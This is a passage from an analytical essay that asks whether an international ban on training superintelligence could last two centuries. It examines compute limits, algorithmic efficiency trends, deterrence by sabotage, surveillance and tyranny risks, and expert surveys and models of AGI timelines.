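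A third set of rules would restrict research, since better methods could otherwise make up for the missing computation. Governments would ban work on more efficient training for general-purpose AI, on training spread across small hidden clusters, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

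The draft's weakest point is how decisions are made. The governing council would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any surprise inspection, so either could block one on its own soil. To compensate, the draft lets each country rely on its own spies and satellites, and lets any member act alone against a project it has good evidence of, using cyberattacks or even air strikes. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if it then worked on superintelligence.

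The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift it once safety researchers had been successful for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project was ready to build one cautiously. They expect this could take decades. They don't claim the treaty would last for centuries, and they warn that changes in AI methods could undermine it much sooner.

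### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a way to enforce restraint without a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could secretly sabotage the training run or, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

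This has one advantage over a treaty based on fear of extinction, because even a government that thinks superintelligence is safe has a reason to stop its rival from getting it first. That motive might last long after people had stopped worrying about machines escaping control.

But the threat would have to work in every crisis for two hundred years. With one serious crisis every ten years, deterrence would need to succeed about 97% of the time to have an even chance of lasting that long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers might protect their projects so well against hacking and sabotage that only missiles could stop them, and that a peace that depended on missile strikes would be dangerously unstable. A rival could easily find and hit a large data centre, but could do little about a project spread over a thousand basements.

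Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep competing in AI for economic and military strength. Their scheme would deter a sudden bid for dominance, but chips and methods would continue to improve, and these improvements would make the next bid cheaper and harder to spot.

### How fast a fixed limit erodes

Suppose a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and the legal limit is 10²⁴. Nobody knows the true requirement, but these figures give the ban a margin of a thousand. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a fraction *g* each year, the margin lasts

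ln(1,000) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If efficiency triples every year, so that *g* is 2, someone could build the system within the limit after about six years. At 10% a year, it would take about 73 years. For the limit to hold for two hundred years, efficiency would have to grow by less than about 3.5% a year. Even if the system needed 10³⁰ FLOP, which would give the ban a margin of a million, efficiency could grow by only about 7% a year for the limit to last that long.

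Most estimates of actual progress are far higher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli compares several. One study found that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Another found a halving every nine months for image recognition. A third found that the computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, estimates recent progress to be higher still, at about sixfold a year.

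These averages may mislead when applied to a ban, because they come from a period when training runs were growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, finds that new methods improve on old ones much more in large runs than in small ones. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might amount to a factor of only 20. They account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold at the largest scales from 2012 to 2023, but Tadepalli calculates that only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on scale.

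| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Years until a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models, many tests combined | 6× | 4 |
| Running a model, fixed science score | 3.2× | 6 |
| Training language models | 2.7× | 7 |
| Training image recognition | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Training at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.35× | 23 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09× | about 80 |

The bottom row is the most encouraging for a ban. If much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, that progress should stop when runs stop growing. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than one of 10¹⁶, so it is already big enough to benefit from methods that work best at scale, including ones not yet invented. The true rate under a ban would probably fall between the extremes, and even the lowest rate in the table would use up the margin in less than a century.

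Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. With a margin of a thousand, a ban lasting from 2026 to 2226 could survive three inventions of that size but not four.

The limit on training leaves other gaps. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep running copies of any whose developers had released them. Some models also give better answers when they run for longer on a question, which a limit on training would not prevent.

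### Would research slow down?

All the rates in the table come from years when AI companies were hiring as fast as they could. Even a partly successful ban would stop most of that hiring, so assuming the same rates would continue is too pessimistic about how well a ban would work.

Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total research done so far doubles. Research effort has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, so all the work to date equals about fourteen months of research at the current pace. The total has therefore doubled quickly, but if effort stopped growing, each doubling would take about twice as long as the last. In the simplest version of the model, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would need about 640 times as much research as people have done so far, or some 740 years at today's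 level of effort.

At the upper end of his range, though, efficiency rises almost sixfold with each doubling of research, and the thousandfold gain would take only 17 years. A ban that eliminated nine-tenths of the research would extend that to about 170 years. So even on unfavourable assumptions, a fixed limit on training might last about two centuries if governments could suppress most AI research, but it might fail within a generation if they only stopped the research from growing.

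That is the best quantitative case for a long ban, but it is fragile. Tadepalli warns that his data are weak and come from different periods. His model also leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. Including them would probably strengthen the case for a ban, because many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, and nobody could legally run the large tests. But he also notes that AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a model, but it is much harder to tell whether someone is using an existing model for forbidden research.

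Tadepalli suggests that governments could prevent a self-sustaining intelligence explosion by slightly slowing gains in efficiency. On his central estimate, cutting the return to research by 6% would be enough. That cut would be far too small to sustain a ban for centuries, because efficiency could still grow steadily without an explosion and use up the margin within a few years.

### How low the requirement could fall

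The human brain is evidence that the computing requirement could eventually fall below any limit that governments could comfortably enforce. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match a brain, thirty years of human experience takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the limit in the MIRI draft. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in that time, roughly as much electricity as an American household uses in six months.

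This comparison is loose. A person is not a superintelligence, and a baby's brain starts with a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. If matching the brain took 10²¹ FLOP a second, the same thirty years would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, far above the limit. Still, people learn far more efficiently than current AI, which suggests, as Scher and colleagues also note, that much better methods exist. No known law of nature keeps the compute required above 10²⁴ FLOP.

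Governments could respond by lowering the limit, and the draft lets officials do so quickly. Each further thousandfold reduction adds as much time as the first margin did. But a single H100 can reach 10²² FLOP in about four months, so a limit much below that would apply to individual machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to try. They want to restrict research mainly so that such monitoring never becomes necessary.

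Cheaper chips would also make a ban harder to enforce, because more people could afford to exceed its limit on computation. Computation per dollar has grown by about half each year, and at that rate the computing power of sixteen H100s would cost a little over $1,000 in fifteen years. A good laptop would then count as a cluster that its owner had to register. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, with better chips and algorithms combined, AI work that costs $1 billion today could cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The draft would ban research into better AI chips, but chips for games and phones would keep improving unless governments restricted those too.

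### Smaller sites and more builders

A ban may fail well before the computing power needed to build superintelligence falls to the legal limit, because inspectors can't find every illegal cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding a site with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

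That is good enough at present. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. But if algorithms became a hundred times as efficient, it could train the same system in about four months. If inspectors can't reliably find clusters of that size, the efficiency gain the ban could withstand is nearer a hundredfold than a thousandfold. For the ban to last two centuries, efficiency would then have to grow by less than about 2.3% a year.

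Miotti, who favours a ban, makes a similar concession in his Persuasion essay. He thinks monitoring would work today because large data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images, but that within a few years the resources needed might become too small to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that although satellites are little use against small clusters, a project that used many of them could still be exposed by whistleblowers or by records of each chip's owners. But smaller projects need fewer people, so they have fewer potential whistleblowers.

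As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more people become able to build a superintelligent system. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. So a ban has to cover everyone who is able to break it, and each additional party makes it more likely to fail.

A ban with a 0.35% risk of failing each year has an even chance of lasting two centuries. If ten states could build a superintelligence and decided independently, each could have an annual risk of breaking the ban of only about 0.035%, or one in 2,900. With a thousand capable states, companies and wealthy individuals, the limit for each would be one in 290,000. If there were ten at the start, each with a risk of one in 2,900, and their number doubled every twenty years, the total annual risk would double every twenty years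 too. The ban would then have an even chance of failing within about sixty years instead of two hundred.

The failures wouldn't be independent. A strong inspectorate would deter everyone at once, which makes these figures too pessimistic. But a single published discovery could give everyone the ability to build superintelligence, and even strict national self-restraint would then help little.

### Watching everyone

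If superintelligence ever came within reach of a home computer, only very broad surveillance could prevent it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if hardly anyone wanted to destroy a city, someone among billions of people would. He concluded that civilisation could survive such a discovery only with extremely effective policing and some form of global government. To illustrate what that might involve, without recommending it, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones whose recordings computers would check for forbidden activity.

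The physicist Max Tegmark includes a similar world among the possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). In this scenario, which he names after George Orwell's *1984*, a human-run surveillance state permanently bans the research that would lead to superintelligence, so people never build it. This is one of the few detailed accounts of lasting restraint, but most people would not want to live in that world.

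Opponents of a ban therefore object that it could lead to a worldwide tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people may end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research without having become tyrannies as a result, and that shared international control and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger.

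The reply is fairly convincing for the proposed treaty, which would monitor large data centres and several thousand specialists for a few decades. It is weaker for longer bans. If a government with these powers had a 1% chance each year of turning into a tyranny, the risk would be about 18% over twenty years and 87% over two hundred. The powers would also have to grow, because the ban would have to cover more machines and people as the computing power needed to build superintelligence fell. Tens of millions of people already have some technical knowledge of AI, and the basic methods are in textbooks.

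A defender could still say that tyranny is better than extinction because people can recover from it, though recovery is less certain when the tyrants have perfect surveillance and no foreign rivals. Such a government might also abandon the ban, since nobody would be left to stop its rulers from building a superintelligence for themselves. They might equally fear superintelligence as the one thing that could overthrow them, in which case the ban would last as long as the regime did.

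### Keeping the rules in force

Even a well-designed inspectorate would depend on the states that support it. The United States and China would run the MIRI treaty. Two hundred years ago the United States already existed, but China was an empire under the Qing dynasty, and Germany and Italy were not yet single countries. To last for centuries, a treaty signed in 2026 would probably have to survive revolutions, wars and the disappearance of some of the governments that signed it.

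In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that human-level AI would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change over time because officials die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An AI system can store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places and correct any copy that changes. In a hard case, officials could restart an early version of the system and ask it how to interpret the rule. An institution that ran on such systems and had more military power than anyone else might face no serious threat from inside or outside.

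If they are right, a ban could last for centuries without each generation having to renew it. But their argument assumes human-level AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. A machine able to understand a new scientific paper and judge whether it brought superintelligence closer might well be able to do such research itself, and someone who stole a copy could use it for that purpose. Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny had the same problem.

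More limited AI could do parts of the job that don't require human-level judgement, such as searching satellite images for data centres, checking records of chip sales and reading training code. This would make inspections cheaper and perhaps harder to corrupt. But people would still decide what the rules meant and whether to keep them, so the institution could still drift from its original purpose.

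A ban that nobody could weaken would also be hard to end even when there was good reason to. The MIRI draft relies on later governments to recognise when researchers have made superintelligence safe and then lift the restrictions. The founders of a permanent institution would instead have to define in advance what would count as proof of safety, though Scher and colleagues say the exact conditions are still open to debate. If the founders set the standard too low, the ban would end too early, and if they set it too high, it might continue long after the danger had passed.

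## How much probability do forecasters give to a delay of a century or more?

Several surveys have asked experts when AI will outperform people at nearly all work. Depending on the survey and its wording, the answers imply a probability of between about a fifth and a half that this won't happen by 2100. News reports usually give only the median date, which is compatible with almost any chance of a very long delay. Most of the survey questions cover no more than a century, so anyone who wants a figure for 2226 has to extrapolate.

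### One chance in five after 2100

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

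If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80% chance that it happens before 2100 gives roughly a 60% chance by 2065, another 20% between 2065 and 2100, and 20% for after 2100 or never. The overall chance then reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These results are approximate because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

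The last 20% covers AGI in 2101, AGI in 2400 and no AGI ever. It also covers a world in which AGI exists but the panelists still can't agree that it does. Such disagreement could easily happen. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said AGI already existed and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. According to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute has already corrected one report that presented forecasts of what panelists would say as probabilities of the events themselves.

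### How the wording changes the answer

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks.

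Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and gave dates for other probabilities too.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of all respondents | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average of all respondents | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median respondent | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

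The answers to the question about tasks therefore leave a probability of a little over 20% for dates after 2100. The answers to the question about occupations leave more than half for dates after 2100, and more than 20% for dates after 2226.

The estimate of 2843 is not very reliable. Each respondent gave only three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves, so the far end of the average depends heavily on a minority with very late forecasts. Adamczewski found that the curves for occupations formed two clusters by 2100, one near zero and one near certainty. If half a group gives 2% and the other half gives 98%, the average is 50%, which nobody in the group believes. Using the median respondent avoids this but hides the sceptical minority, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that it was the better method.

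Fitting a curve to a respondent's answers can also nearly eliminate the probability they gave to late dates. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, leaving 10% for later, but the fitted curve left only 0.02%. Adamczewski found that such errors made little difference to the combined results, though they matter more for estimating the chance of a long delay than for estimating the median.

The raw answers are the closest evidence on a two-century delay. When people were asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every occupation, about 15% chose a date at least 200 years away. When the question was about tasks, about 15% chose a date at least 50 years away, so far fewer people expected a delay of two centuries.

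Asking for probabilities instead of dates also changes the result. When the question was about tasks, respondents asked how long it would take to reach a 90% chance gave a median of 50 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 50%. The ten-year difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers for tasks and occupations differ so much. The occupation group first had to consider particular jobs, including surgery, and think of one that machines would be among the last to take over, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. The LessWrong forum post *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that the gap should be small because competition would push firms to automate even their chief executives. But this argument is about what firms would do, and respondents were told to consider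 only what machines could do.

AI Impacts published another round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the even-odds dates were now 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The date for occupations still leaves nearly half the probability after 2100, but it is 66 years earlier than the 2164 given in the 2022 survey, about two and a half years before. If a few new AI models can change the forecasts that much, respondents probably don't know much about the twenty-second century.

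### The step to superintelligence

All these dates are for machines that outperform human workers, which need not be superintelligent. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years and a 60% chance that they would follow within thirty, which leaves a 40% chance of a longer wait.

A 60% chance of superintelligence over thirty years is equivalent to about 3% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of waiting more than a century would be about 5%. But if the remaining 40% came entirely from people who expect intelligence to hit a ceiling just above the human level, the chance of waiting more than a century would be 40%.

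The Cybernews poll asked about superintelligence directly, and 12.7% of respondents, about 13 people, thought it could take more than 25 years. That group combines anyone who expects superintelligence in 2055 with anyone who expects it in 2300. The poll also counts people's best guesses, and someone whose best guess is 2035 might still give a 10% chance to a delay of two centuries.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of those polled thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. Such a breakthrough could take a long time, but it could also come next year.

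### Counting years of failure

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that gives some probability to AGI arriving very late, without relying on anyone's opinion about current AI. His *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* treats each year since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

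Every failure is a reason to think the chance of success is lower. Let *f* be the chance one would have given to the first year. With a standard assumption about how uncertain that estimate is, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*),

and the chance of *m* further failures in a row is

(1/*f* − 1 + *n*) / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used for coin flips, corresponds to an *f* of one half. Davidson rejected that value because it implies that people in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. After comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, he preferred a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

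By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of 80 more by 2100 was 363/443, or 82%, so the chance of AGI by then was 18%. Davidson also tried counting increases in research effort or computation, instead of years, as attempts. Combining these versions, he estimated about a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. His central estimate therefore gave about an 80% chance that AGI would arrive later or never, the reverse of the panel's answer in 2026.

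Running the calendar-year version again from the end of 2026, after 70 failures, gives the following results.

| Chance of success in the first year | No AGI by 2100 | No AGI by 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 49% | 26% |
| 1/100 | 70% | 46% |
| 1/300 | 83% | 65% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 84% |

Davidson's central value implies that a delay of two centuries is more likely than not. The chance of success next year would be about 0.27%, and it would fall with each year that passed without success.

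The model is badly dated because it counts a year as a failure however close people came to succeeding. In it, 1974, when AI was heading into a slump, counts the same as 2026, when an AI system apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem. The calendar-year version also ignores the enormous growth in research. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, which was much weaker in 2021. His model still shows that someone who knew only that researchers had tried for seventy years could reasonably expect a very long wait, so the case for a shorter wait has to rest on what machines can now do.

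### Should we trust the forecasters?

Experts have recently underestimated AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

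These errors suggest that part of the probability on late dates comes from forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress. They are weaker evidence against the rest. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a limit on intelligence, or to a lasting ban, could be surprised by how quickly AI improved this year and still have no reason to change that 20%.

The choice of respondents could bias the results in either direction. People who work on AI may be too optimistic about their own field. But Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less, and only 10% of the people it invited replied. The shortage of company researchers may make the forecasts later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that the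 academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

Few respondents can have thought about 2100 for long. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the institute's early surveys, which covered many questions. Superforecasters have better records than most experts, but those records come from forecasting events months or a few years away.

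Forecasting platforms give earlier dates and even less information about the chance of a very long delay. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, but a median that early is consistent with either a 1% or a 20% chance of a delay past 2100. Metaculus also can't score a forecast until the event happens or the question closes, so its users have little incentive to think hard about the next century.

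The best-known individual forecasts have moved back and forth within a few years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo pushed their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. By November their group had published an update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), in whose title they predict an intelligence explosion in 2027. Even if a forecaster firmly expects one in 2027, we can't infer from that what they think will happen if the year passes without one.

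### What the late tail contains

Two of the surveys give roughly a 20% chance to dates after 2100, but the two figures cover different causes of delay. AI Impacts told respondents to the tasks question to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those instructions rule out most catastrophes and any ban on using machines that people already know how to build. They probably rule out a ban on research too, if respondents counted one as a disruption. So the 20% should mostly reflect limits on how capable AI can become and stalls in progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system, so its figure can also include delays from a successful ban or a ruinous war.

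If experts thought a lasting ban was likely, we might expect the institute's panelists to put clearly more probability on a very long delay than the other group did, and they didn't. But this is weak evidence, because the two groups answered in different years and used different definitions. The institute also asked its panelists what might block AGI by 2040. Their answers could help explain a short delay, but those obstacles might not last until 2100.

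*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, does separate the causes of delay. It multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The five conditions about technology and cost have a combined probability of about 1%. The other five are avoiding delays from regulation (70%), war (70%), pandemics (90%), economic depression (95%) and AI itself (90%). Multiplying all ten gives a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

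That total is very sensitive to the technical estimates. If each of those five chances were 80%, the total would be about 12%. One commenter questioned the 40% given to AI learning faster than people do, since people pick up most physical skills within ten years and the forecast allowed twenty. The essay's forecast also requires cheap robots, which superintelligence does not. But a two-century forecast needs the same method of estimating each obstacle separately, and it would also have to estimate how long each obstacle would last. A war that delayed AI past 2043, for example, might delay it only to 2050.

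Suppose there is a 20% chance that every capable country soon agrees to a ban. To account for half of the panel's 20%, the ban would need a 50% chance of lasting until 2100, or an annual failure rate of about 0.9%. At 3% a year, the lower of the two rough rates from past bans, its chance of lasting until 2100 would be only about 10%, and it would account for two percentage points of the panel's 20%. Its chance of lasting until 2226 would be about one in 440.
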